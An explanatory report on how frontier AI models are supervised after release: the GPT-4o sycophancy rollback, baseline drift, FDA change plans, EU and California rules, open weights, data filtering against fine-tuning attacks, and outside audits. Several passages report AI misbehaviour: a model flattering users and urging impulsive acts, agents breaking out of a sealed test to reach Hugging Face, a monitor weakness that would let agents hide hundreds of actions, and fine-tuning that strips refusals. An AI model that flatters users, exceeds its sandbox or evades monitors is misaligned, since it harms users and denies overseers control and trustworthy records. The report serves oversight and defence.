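OpenAI had most of these steps in place in April 2025 and still released a harmful update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The update made the model *sycophantic*, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company recognised that this could endanger people's mental health. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If such an update led one in a million of them to do something seriously harmful, that would be 500 people.

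The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory, fresher data, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new reward probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

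OpenAI's automated tests of the combined model generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. None of the tests used for release decisions tracked sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and researchers at the company were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI decided that the users' approval outweighed the testers' doubts and launched the update.

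The trial with users was a poor check on this mistake. OpenAI had trained the model partly to win users' approval, then treated their approval as evidence that the model was ready. A flaw in the reward could therefore go undetected in the trial.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff watched the results over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night they changed the model's instructions, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults. If OpenAI had limited the update to 5 per cent of users that weekend, about 25 million weekly users would have received it instead of 500 million.

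Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems with deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was hard to quantify. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and let some volunteers try updates early. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the effects to be small, but it concluded that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch" and planned to announce even subtle changes.

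These were plans, published four days after the withdrawal began. OpenAI later held back GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it was more deceptive than its predecessor, which suggests that bad behaviour can now stop a release.

### Small declines that add up

GPT-4o changed enough in one update for users to notice within days. A series of smaller changes can do more damage without any of them attracting attention. Suppose a company accepts an update if its rate of dangerous answers is no more than 10 per cent higher than the previous version's. After *n* updates, the rate could have risen by a factor of

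1.1ⁿ

If each update raises the rate of dangerous answers by 10%, twelve updates multiply it by 1.1¹² ≈ 3.1. A model that started with 100 dangerous answers per million could then give about 314, even though every update passed. With monthly updates, the rate could rise almost tenfold in two years.

The company can prevent this by comparing each update with a fixed baseline, such as the version that passed the last full review. If it allows the same 10 per cent margin above the baseline, two successive updates that each worsen the rate by 10 per cent would raise it by 21 per cent in total, and the second would fail. Comparing each update with the previous version still helps show which change caused a problem.

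A fixed baseline also makes a decline easier to detect. If a model fails 1 per cent of its tests, the company needs to run about 163,000 tests on each version to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a 10 per cent rise in the failure rate, to 1.1 per cent. Detecting the 3.1-fold rise after twelve such updates would take only about 700 tests of each version. A company that tolerates no decline, but runs only a few thousand tests and compares each version with the previous one, could miss the same 3.1-fold rise.

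The company has to keep the old version available, because test questions go out of date or leak into training data, and when staff write new ones, they need to run both versions on them to keep the comparison fair. They should also tighten the limit if the model becomes more capable, since a dangerous answer from a better model may be more useful to an attacker. Someone should have to justify any decision to move the baseline, or the baseline will drift too.

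### Approving medical updates in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can supervise updates to medical devices without reviewing each one. A manufacturer must normally get the FDA's permission again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under a law passed in December 2022, the manufacturer can instead submit a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without asking again.

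The plan has three parts, according to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). It describes the changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely effects. In the December 2024 text of its guidance, the FDA recommends including only a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test. Each needs pass marks set in advance. The text gives invented examples of changes that a plan would and wouldn't cover:

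| Device software | Change that needs no new review | Change that needs one |
|---|---|---|
| Warns when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable | Retraining that cuts false alarms and keeps detection within an agreed margin of the original device | Claiming that the software can now predict instability before it starts |
| Analyses images of skin lesions for a clinician | Running on smartphones with cameras that meet the agreed standard | Using a heat-sensing camera, or offering the software directly to patients |
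| Recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for an agreed group of patients, with the agreed tests | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard |

Updated versions of the patient monitor are compared with the original device, so a series of slightly worse versions couldn't pass. In the ventilator example, the manufacturer had planned the change but loses its advance permission because it replaced the test. Without that rule, a manufacturer whose update failed could look for an easier test.

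The FDA also asks manufacturers whether they have criteria or a plan for returning to an earlier version. A manufacturer that departs from its plan may be breaking the law, and the agency can go to court or have the devices seized. The final guidance of August 2025 includes a flowchart for deciding when a change still needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

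A similar plan for a chatbot could approve some changes in advance, such as retraining to reduce mistaken refusals, as long as the model stayed within fixed limits for dangerous capabilities and harmful answers. New tools, longer memory, access for more people or an unexpected ability would trigger a new review.

The medical version, however, depends on each device having a stated purpose. The FDA can ask whether software still detects unstable patients because that is what the manufacturer sells it to do. A chatbot has thousands of uses, and the ability that matters most may be one that nobody planned. Chatbot developers also lack a regulator to authorise the first version, since neither the EU AI Act nor the American state laws require official approval before a general-purpose model is released. A developer could still write such a plan for itself, but would then be free to change the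 pass marks.

### Legal duties after a modification

European rules treat a developer differently from someone else who modifies its model. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a model that its original developer trains further is legally still the same model, even after release. The developer's duties continue, but an update doesn't automatically restart them.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act, fills part of this gap. Developers who sign the code's safety chapter, reproduced in *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), commit to assessing risks throughout a model's life. They run lighter tests at "trigger points" they define in advance, such as a date, an amount of training, wider user access, more computation per answer, or new tools. If these tests or later monitoring reveal a problem,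 they must broaden their assessment or repeat the full one.

Developers must carry out a full assessment before a model first goes on the market, and again when set conditions for updating their report to the EU's AI Office are met. They must also leave a safety margin for later gains in the model's ability and for safeguards that stop working. If the risks become unacceptable, they must take measures that can include restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. These rules suit frequent updates better than a single inspection at launch would, though the developer chooses most of the triggers.

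Other companies that modify a model rarely acquire such duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a modifier becomes a provider, the Act's term for the company legally responsible for a model, only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, the modification would have to use more than 6 × 10²⁴. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* says that if the modifier doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

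A modifier who crosses the threshold usually has to document only the changes and the new training data. But artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* says that modifiers of models with systemic risk must meet all the duties for such models, including notifying the Commission.

Because the threshold is high, a small firm that fine-tunes a model on its product catalogue doesn't have to document someone else's model. But the threshold is a poor measure of danger, because a short round of fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals. The European Commission says that its guidelines aren't legally binding and that each case must be assessed individually, so exceptions are possible. Under the guidelines as written, most people who remove a model's safeguards don't take on a provider's duties.

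California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish a report on each new model and on any "substantially modified" version of an existing one. A large developer must explain in its safety framework how it decides which modifications are substantial, so it largely sets its own threshold. An update that changes a model's manner more than its abilities, as one update to GPT-4o did, might not count.

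### Weights that anyone can download

OpenAI could withdraw the GPT-4o update because the model ran on computers it controlled. The developer of an open-weight model instead gives people a file of weights to run on their own computers. Their requests never pass through the developer's servers, so it can't screen conversations or suspend accounts. Users can delete a classifier supplied with the model, and they can keep the old version after the developer publishes a safer one. Licence terms may forbid dangerous uses, but the developer would have to find out about those uses before it could enforce the terms.

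Withdrawing the original download doesn't remove the copies people have already made. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reports that Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, still circulates widely even though its makers withdrew it after people discovered that it could produce images of child sexual abuse. The same article criticises the Chinese company DeepSeek for releasing the weights of a powerful model, V3.2, in December 2025 without mentioning any safety tests. DeepSeek may have run tests without publishing them, and the article says V3.2 is unlikely to be capable enough to be truly dangerous. But it warns that a later model could be, and that nobody would find out until people had downloaded it.

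Developers can't fully recall a model once its weights are public, so they have to do much more of the supervision before release. Testers need to switch off the model's refusals, and also train copies specifically to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon and see how capable those copies become. Developers can also offer the model as a hosted service first and watch how people use it while they can still withdraw it.

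### Safeguards that survive modification

Most safeguards are added late in training, when the model already has the dangerous knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that safety training at this stage tends to put a thin "wrapper" over an ability instead of removing it. A little more training can then bring the ability back. The paper reports that fine-tuning could consistently undo existing protections within several hundred steps.

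Researchers tried to keep knowledge of dangerous biology out of AI models from the start by filtering the training data. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. Software searched the documents for terms associated with the subject, and about 92 per cent passed without further checks. In the strictest version, the researchers discarded the rest. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents for the last phase of training and restored those it judged harmless. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation used for training.

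The researchers measured the effect of the filtering with questions about biology that is related to weapons but not dangerous in itself. Always picking the longest answer scored 46 per cent on the original multiple-choice test, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In another version of the test, where the models couldn't compare the options, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtering had no noticeable effect on unrelated abilities.

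The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what safeguards added after training had withstood. They also kept their protection after fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The same harmless training quickly undid *circuit breaking*, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, so a customer could remove that safeguard by accident.

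Each attack took about 17 hours on two processors, which is little compute by the standards of AI development. It used about one token for every 1,800 in the original training, so its compute was roughly 1/600 of the EU's threshold for modifiers, which is one-third of the original training compute. An attacker with more money could train for much longer, and the experiment doesn't show how much training would restore the knowledge.

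O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, and answered well when given a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood both further training and supplied passages. The researchers also trained models on deliberately false biology to strengthen the filtering, but this brought no clear improvement and often raised the models' scores.

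An agent can look up some of what a filter removes, so filtering protects best when the dangerous knowledge is hard to find or recognise. The models were also small and were tested on facts, which is much easier than guiding a beginner through laboratory work. The method would probably be harder to apply to cyberattacks, which require much the same skills as defence.

### The case for open release

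Open weights let people study and adapt models that they could not afford to train. Researchers can examine a model's internal activity, repeat a developer's tests and look for faults that the developer missed. O'Brien and colleagues released their own models so that others could test the safeguards. Open release also spreads power over the technology beyond a few companies. A hospital can run a model on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone, which avoids the conflict between privacy and monitoring.

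An organisation that runs an open model can find it easier to supervise than a hosted one. A hospital can test a downloaded version and keep using it for years, while a company that hosts a model can change it overnight, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

For a model without seriously dangerous abilities, these benefits probably outweigh the loss of control. The argument for release is weaker for a model that could give a beginner expert help with a biological weapon, because a single misuse could kill thousands of people. Keeping such a model private may achieve little if equally capable weights are already public, but it still matters if the model would be the first of its kind to become public. Estimates in 2026 put open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability, so holding back the first model may only delay public access to those abilities. Supervisors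 can use the delay to repair vulnerable software or prepare other defences.

### Supervising hosts, computing and physical supplies

Some proposals rely on other businesses that an attacker still has to deal with. For example, websites that host models could require developers to publish safety tests, and could remove copies altered for harmful purposes. Removing them would make them harder to find, but people could still share the files directly.

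Companies that rent out computing power could check who their customers are and investigate suspicious use. This is most promising for large operations, which need a lot of hardware. A model with a trillion weights, stored at half a byte each, needs 500 gigabytes of memory, and running thousands of agents at once takes many specialised processors. But a provider would struggle to pick out a 17-hour fine-tuning job on two processors from thousands of harmless jobs. Inspecting every job closely would expose customers' private work, and an attacker with suitable hardware wouldn't need a provider.

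Supervisors can also guard the later steps of an attack. Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences and check who the buyers are. This works whichever AI model the buyer used, if any. It leaves gaps if some suppliers don't take part or if an attacker can make the material without them.

Cyberattacks may not require buying anything physical, so the equivalent defence is to fix software flaws before attackers exploit them. Fraudsters usually have to move money, which gives banks a chance to stop them. Each of these checks covers only one kind of harm, and somebody has to build it before the weights that make it necessary become public.

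## Checking the developers from outside

In most of the supervision described so far, AI companies check their own models. Their staff know the systems best and can act fastest. But the companies also control the evidence, and they lose money whenever they delay a release.

Suppose a company could remove a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $1 trillion disaster by holding back a model for a month, at a cost of $200 million. The delay would prevent an average of $1 billion of damage, so it would be well worth it for society. But if the company is worth $100 billion, its owners can't lose more than that. Waiting would save them an average of only $100 million, half of what it costs them. They would do better financially by releasing the model, even if they judged the risk correctly.

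The company also decides much of what outsiders learn. It picks which test results to publish, and after the Hugging Face attack OpenAI chose the seven days that METR and Redwood Research would examine. Making companies publish more would help only partly, because some details should stay secret, such as a full description of a gap in a sandbox, which would help anyone who wanted to exploit it. Somebody outside the company therefore has to have access to unpublished information.

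### Four kinds of outside check

In a *commissioned test*, a developer gives an outside team a model and asks it to look for particular dangers. OpenAI has done this with early versions of its models since GPT-4, and lets the teams use their own methods. The teams tested how well GPT-5 could deceive people, work alone for long periods, plan laboratory work and carry out cyberattacks. Government institutes run such tests too. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's voluntary agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute.

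A *periodic audit* compares a company's practices with a standard at set intervals, as accountants check its books. An *embedded evaluator* is an outside assessor with ongoing access inside the company. A *government supervisor* has legal powers to demand information and intervene.

| Type of check | What the outsider can see | Who usually pays | Who controls publication | Power to stop work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
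| Commissioned test | A model, for days or weeks | The developer or the tester | The contract, which may give the developer a veto | None |
| Periodic audit | Records, systems and staff that the audit rules cover | The developer | The contract or the law | None directly, though failing may have legal consequences |
| Embedded evaluator | Work in progress, as far as the agreement allows | The developer, a donor or a shared fund | The agreement, usually with redactions | None, unless the agreement grants it |
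| Government supervisor | Whatever the law lets it demand | Taxpayers, or the industry through fees | The supervisor, which keeps most of it confidential | Yes, within legal limits |

An embedded evaluator who learns on Friday that an unsafe training run will start on Monday can warn the managers, and perhaps later the public, but can't stop the run. A supervisor might be able to, but only if it finds out by Monday.

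Outside testers can cause accidents. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two of its testing partners had found models going beyond the intended limits of a cybersecurity test. Outside testers therefore need sandboxes and monitors as good as the developer's.

### The case for a government supervisor

Wills proposes a law that would forbid companies from certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of compute, unless they submit to supervision. Developers would start by sending regular reports on their work, safety measures and test results. Supervisors could then look into anything that worried them, as bank supervisors do. At first they might mostly pass good safety practices between companies. In extreme cases, they could revoke a company's licence.

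Like Schuett and colleagues, he prefers this to detailed rules while the risks are so uncertain. A government could set up early warning now and impose heavier duties only if the evidence justified them. Companies would have a reason to be open, since a supervisor that trusts a company can watch it less closely. Supervisors could also learn about model abilities that a developer has discovered but not announced, including those of models that only its staff use.

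In a longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills says supervision should be used only if no other form of regulation can achieve the aim, the aim matters more than the dangers of giving officials so much discretion, and supervision could achieve it. He argues that frontier AI meets these conditions. The claim that no other regulation would work is the hardest to establish, because the first state laws on frontier developers are so new that nobody knows how much they can achieve.

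Wills also recognizes the dangers of supervision. The best known is *regulatory capture*, in which officials come to serve the industry they oversee. A supervisor who spends every day with a company's staff may start to see things their way, or hope for a job there, and AI companies can pay far more than a government. Remedies from banking include moving supervisors to a different company at least every five years, making them wait several years before working for one they supervised, and having a single team examine the same issue at several companies. But moving supervisors loses knowledge that took years to build, and restricting their later careers makes them harder to hire.

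Officials can also use their discretion arbitrarily. They might delay one company's launch and allow a rival's very similar one, and neither company would know in advance what it had to do. This is harder to correct because supervisors promise confidentiality so that companies will speak frankly, and the public therefore can't easily tell whether the supervisors are too lenient or too harsh. A government could have a second agency review their decisions, though its staff would need access to the same confidential information.

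*Scope creep* is the tendency for an agency to take on more and more tasks. Lawmakers might ask an AI supervisor to deal with privacy, discrimination and copyright as well, until it had little time left for catastrophic risks. Wills would limit the supervisor to the most serious risks and the companies with the most capable models. He also warns that spies and criminals would target a supervisor that held several companies' secrets. Supervisors could reduce that danger by examining model weights at each company's offices, which avoids creating a second copy that could be stolen.

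### Lessons from banks and nuclear plants

Banking gives the clearest idea of what such supervision would involve. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve had a team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Large banks send daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports, and supervisors spend most of their time reading them. They mainly judge whether the bank manages its risks well, and examine the underlying data when a question is especially important or a report looks misleading. They also meet staff regularly and ask how the bank decided to accept a particular risk. A supervisor of AI developers could work the same way, starting by assessing their risk management and repeating a safety test itself if the result seemed surprising.

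The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission goes further and gives *resident inspectors* their own offices at power plants. This suits nuclear power because much of the danger lies in pumps, valves and the people operating them, which inspectors can observe in person. An AI company's evidence is mostly digital, so supervisors could do much of their work remotely. Even in banking, one American regulator stations staff permanently at some banks, while British regulators generally don't.

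Supervising three to six frontier companies with teams as large as the Federal Reserve's would take 45 to 120 people in total. Fees charged to the companies could fund these teams, as is common in finance.

The comparison has limits. Bank supervisors can use *value at risk*, an estimate of how much a bank might lose in a bad period, and nuclear regulators can use *core damage frequency*, an estimate of how often a reactor core would suffer serious damage. Both are imperfect, but no equally accepted number exists for the danger of an AI model. An AI supervisor would have to weigh arguments and incomplete tests, which requires more discretion and leaves more room for mistakes. A model in training can also change more in a week than a reactor does in years.

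Supervisors in both industries depend on the company to select and explain most of what they see. This would be a bigger problem in AI, because an AI company may not understand its own systems. OpenAI was slow to realise that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, so a supervisor who read only its management reports would have known no more than the managers. A supervisor with access to the raw incident records might have asked in late May why agents in a sealed-off test were reaching the internet.

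Close supervision of banks did not prevent the 2008 financial crisis. Examiners had looked at banks one at a time and neglected the risks that banks created for one another. They later added *stress tests*, which estimate how a bank would cope if other institutions failed, and more reviews of several banks at once. AI supervisors could make the same mistake if they studied each developer's agents separately and ignored how agents from different developers interact.

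### How nine industries divide the work

Governments can do some checks themselves and leave others to private firms. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues examined how nine auditing systems divide this work. The systems covered aircraft certification, radio devices, medical software, company accounts, financial securities, large online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power networks and government contractors. All were American except the one for online platforms.

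They scored each case on how uncertain and severe the risks were, how hard it was to verify a company's claims, how sensitive the information was, how concentrated the industry was and how rare the auditors' skills were. They compared these scores with the part public bodies played in designing audits, collecting evidence, judging it and checking the auditors.

Public bodies did more of the auditing where the risks were greater and a few large companies dominated. In nuclear cybersecurity, they judge the evidence themselves and share the work of collecting it with the plants' staff. Private organisations do most of the auditing of radio devices, because there are too many devices for officials to test, each can do relatively little harm, and standard tests are available.

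Stein and colleagues used this pattern to suggest a division of work for AI:

| Type of check | Who should do it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for critical dangers that need access to a model's internals | Public bodies, or experts they appoint | Independence matters most, and the results could help an attacker |
| Standard question-and-answer tests through the normal interface | Private auditors under public oversight | The tests need little secret information, and competition may improve them |
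| Reviews of a company's risk management | Private auditors under public oversight | Other industries already have mature methods |
| Most reviews of security | Private auditors under public oversight, except where the information is especially sensitive | Many firms already have the skills |

This is a sensible starting point, but the evidence for it is indirect. The study describes what governments do, but it did not measure which systems prevent more harm. Some scores are also crude. Stein and colleagues, for instance, estimated public concern by counting Google News results. With only nine cases, a pattern could easily reflect the history of a few agencies.

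They estimate that a public body in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the European Union may need hundreds of staff for AI audits. They reached this figure by scaling the staff of existing regulators to the size of the American generative AI industry, which they put at $25 billion in 2024. They call it a rough first estimate and accept that an industry's revenue may be a poor guide to how many audits it needs. They also expect some tests to take up to a dozen people for a single threat, so an agency examining one model for five such threats at once could need 60 people.

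Many of the staff would have to be specialists. Technical experts make up more than 70 per cent of the auditing teams at the US Food and Drug Administration, because the teams judge complicated products. An agency that only oversees private auditors can employ more generalists. Stein and colleagues suggest that the agency keep a list of accredited experts from universities and industry whom it could call on at short notice when its work suddenly increases.

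### The shortage of outside experts

So far, the teams that have worked inside AI companies are much smaller. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges that few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure outside assessments of frontier models.

In the independent investigation of the Hugging Face attack, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, two at first and the rest on later visits, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they left a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. Longer access would have let people check more of the agents' work.

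A small team with good access can find serious faults. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring. The researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. They also found a way that OpenAI's coding agents might have escaped their security restrictions and acted with all of a user's permissions.

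OpenAI told the researchers it had repaired every weakness that affected its products' safeguards, but they had not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers couldn't reveal on their own what it had removed, or that it had removed anything. So the review probably improved OpenAI's monitoring, but it did much less to give outsiders a reason to trust that monitoring.

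### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

An auditor who depends on a company for future work has a reason to be lenient. Stein and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan that tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely than the others to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

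The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the source of payment mattered. Measuring smoke is also much simpler than judging an AI model, and rechecking a reading needs little more than a second instrument. But the experiment is unusually strong evidence that auditors' incentives affect what they report.

In an essay published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on all frontier AI companies to accept embedded evaluators. According to Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*, he wanted the evaluators to have "ongoing, employee-like access" and to check whether companies keep their safety commitments, report incidents and assess how models behave. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give outsiders similar access.

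Six days later, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended. The evaluators are to have access comparable to an employee's, so that they can watch training, follow release decisions and speak directly to staff. Anthropic admits there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. The arrangement isn't exclusive, and ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* says that Accenture will evaluate other developers too.

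Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, or at least $400 million a year together. Half of that would pay for 500 staff at $400,000 each per year. That would be comparable in size to the public agency Stein and colleagues have in mind, but the evaluators would work for a firm that one of the developers pays.

Anthropic says it is funding Accenture directly because the work is urgent, and that the money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what independence requires. They wrote that frontier AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant business with it, and that no reward should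 depend on its findings.

Accenture appears to fail the test of having no other significant business. Anthropic (2025) had announced nine months earlier that the two companies were forming a joint business group to sell Claude to large organisations, and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on it. A damaging report on Claude could hurt Accenture's sales, so readers will have more reason to doubt a favourable one. Faculty's staff won't necessarily hide what they find, though, and Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI may improve its tests.

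Non-profit organisations face such doubts too. Anthropic is also talking to METR, which would use its own funding. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser, have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. AI safety is a small field, and most people qualified to judge a frontier developer have worked with one or know people who do. Requiring evaluators to disclose these ties, and using several evaluators with different backers, is more realistic than looking for experts who have no ties.

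### The four assessors at OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, which it calls embedded assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on their task, they may receive material including unfinished models, source code, training data, monitoring records, and conversations with researchers and engineers.

| Assessor | What it will examine | An important limit |
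|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether its safeguards would detect this | OpenAI approves which staff it can interview |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, including what its monitors missed | It covers a single training run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking | It can't publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use |
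| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

The assessments also differ in length. Apollo is sending six people for four months, while Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay at OpenAI's offices. Transluce hopes to return for about eight weeks in early 2027 with broader access, including information on how test results affect release decisions. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run. OpenAI and METR also intend to review OpenAI's monitors more broadly, but have not yet agreed on what the review will cover.

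Apollo's assessment is the most detailed and will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for undermining supervision, that demanding tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. These would be useful parts of a safety case, because each can be false while the others are true. For example, a model might never have tried to undermine its supervisors, even though nobody would notice if it did.

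thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's rules for publishing its two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. This is an improvement on the summer review, in which METR and Redwood couldn't disclose the removals independently.

The rules on interviews are stricter. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can prove it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but it gives the company some control over the evidence that would embarrass it most.

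If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive with them. An engineer who wants to report a manager's decision in confidence is unlikely to accept that. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets out procedures for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and observing cooling-off periods, so the company has recognised some of the usual threats to an auditor's independence.

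### Is this employee-like access?

Many AI safety researchers say that these terms fall well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow tasks and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. She argues that employees help an evaluator see what it has missed, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

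Mother Jones objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of the investigation and sets different terms for each assessor. Mother Jones's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support much of the criticism. thezvi welcomes the four projects and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners, but he points out that none of the projects will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. Checking this was one of the main tasks in Amodei's proposal. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work than an independent check.

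OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list, and that they have a way to get official statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

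The lack of standards is a fair reason to begin with short trials, but it doesn't explain why the trials differ from the promise. "Employee-like" already sets a standard, since an ordinary employee can speak to colleagues without asking the company to approve each one.

Developers also have good reason not to show outsiders everything employees see. They fear that evaluators, especially those who work for several developers, will take trade secrets to competitors. OpenAI's summer visitors had escorts and used computers that never left the building. Limiting what evaluators can take away in this way hinders an investigation less than limiting what they can learn inside.

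The dispute grew more bitter because of the three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed in October. All three had worked closely on the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and one, Tomek Korbak, was OpenAI's technical contact for its evaluators. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to withdraw quietly. Another, Mikita Balesni, said that in the week he left, outside auditors were negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access, although Altman had already promised much more.

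OpenAI maintains that the three broke its rules on sensitive information. Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the three shared and what the rules allowed. Either way, an engineer who has seen three colleagues lose their jobs after working with outside investigators may decide to tell the next assessor as little as possible. Written rules on what staff may share, agreed before an assessment starts, would protect both the employees and the company's secrets.

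### From voluntary checks to legal duties

OpenAI and Anthropic chose their evaluators and agreed the terms with them, so either company could offer less access next year. A law could make outside checks compulsory. Illinois has gone furthest among the American states that regulate frontier developers, with the audit requirement in its SB 315. But a developer that hires its own auditor can still choose one with a reputation for leniency, which is the weakness that the Gujarat experiment addressed.

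Two California bills from 2025 took different approaches. SB 813, as introduced, resembled Ball's plan for private governance. The state's attorney general would approve private bodies to certify AI models, and developers could use the certificate as a defence in lawsuits over harm the model had caused. That would give companies a strong reason to seek certification without forcing them to. It could also lead certifiers to compete for customers by lowering their standards, so the plan would depend on the attorney general's willingness to withdraw approval from lenient certifiers.

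AB 1405 focused on the auditors, who would have to enrol with a state agency. Members of the public could report auditors' misconduct. A register would make it harder for auditors with a record of careless work to keep finding customers, though it can't show whether an auditor is competent.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that the accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. OpenAI says that its embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord. The accord covers more companies than any of the agreements with individual evaluators, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so a company could stop answering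 its auditor's questions without breaking the law.

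## Acting on what supervision finds

A supervisor who sees a warning sign can respond in many ways, from blocking one message to asking a court to stop a company's work. Developers need to choose among these responses before an emergency. *Deployment corrections* (2023) explores contingency plans for when risk management before release falls short.

| Response | Who can order it | How fast it works | Cost if the alarm is false |
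|---|---|---|---|
| Block a request | The provider's software | Under a second | One user loses an answer |
| Suspend an account | The provider's staff or software | Minutes, once someone decides | A customer loses a service it may rely on |
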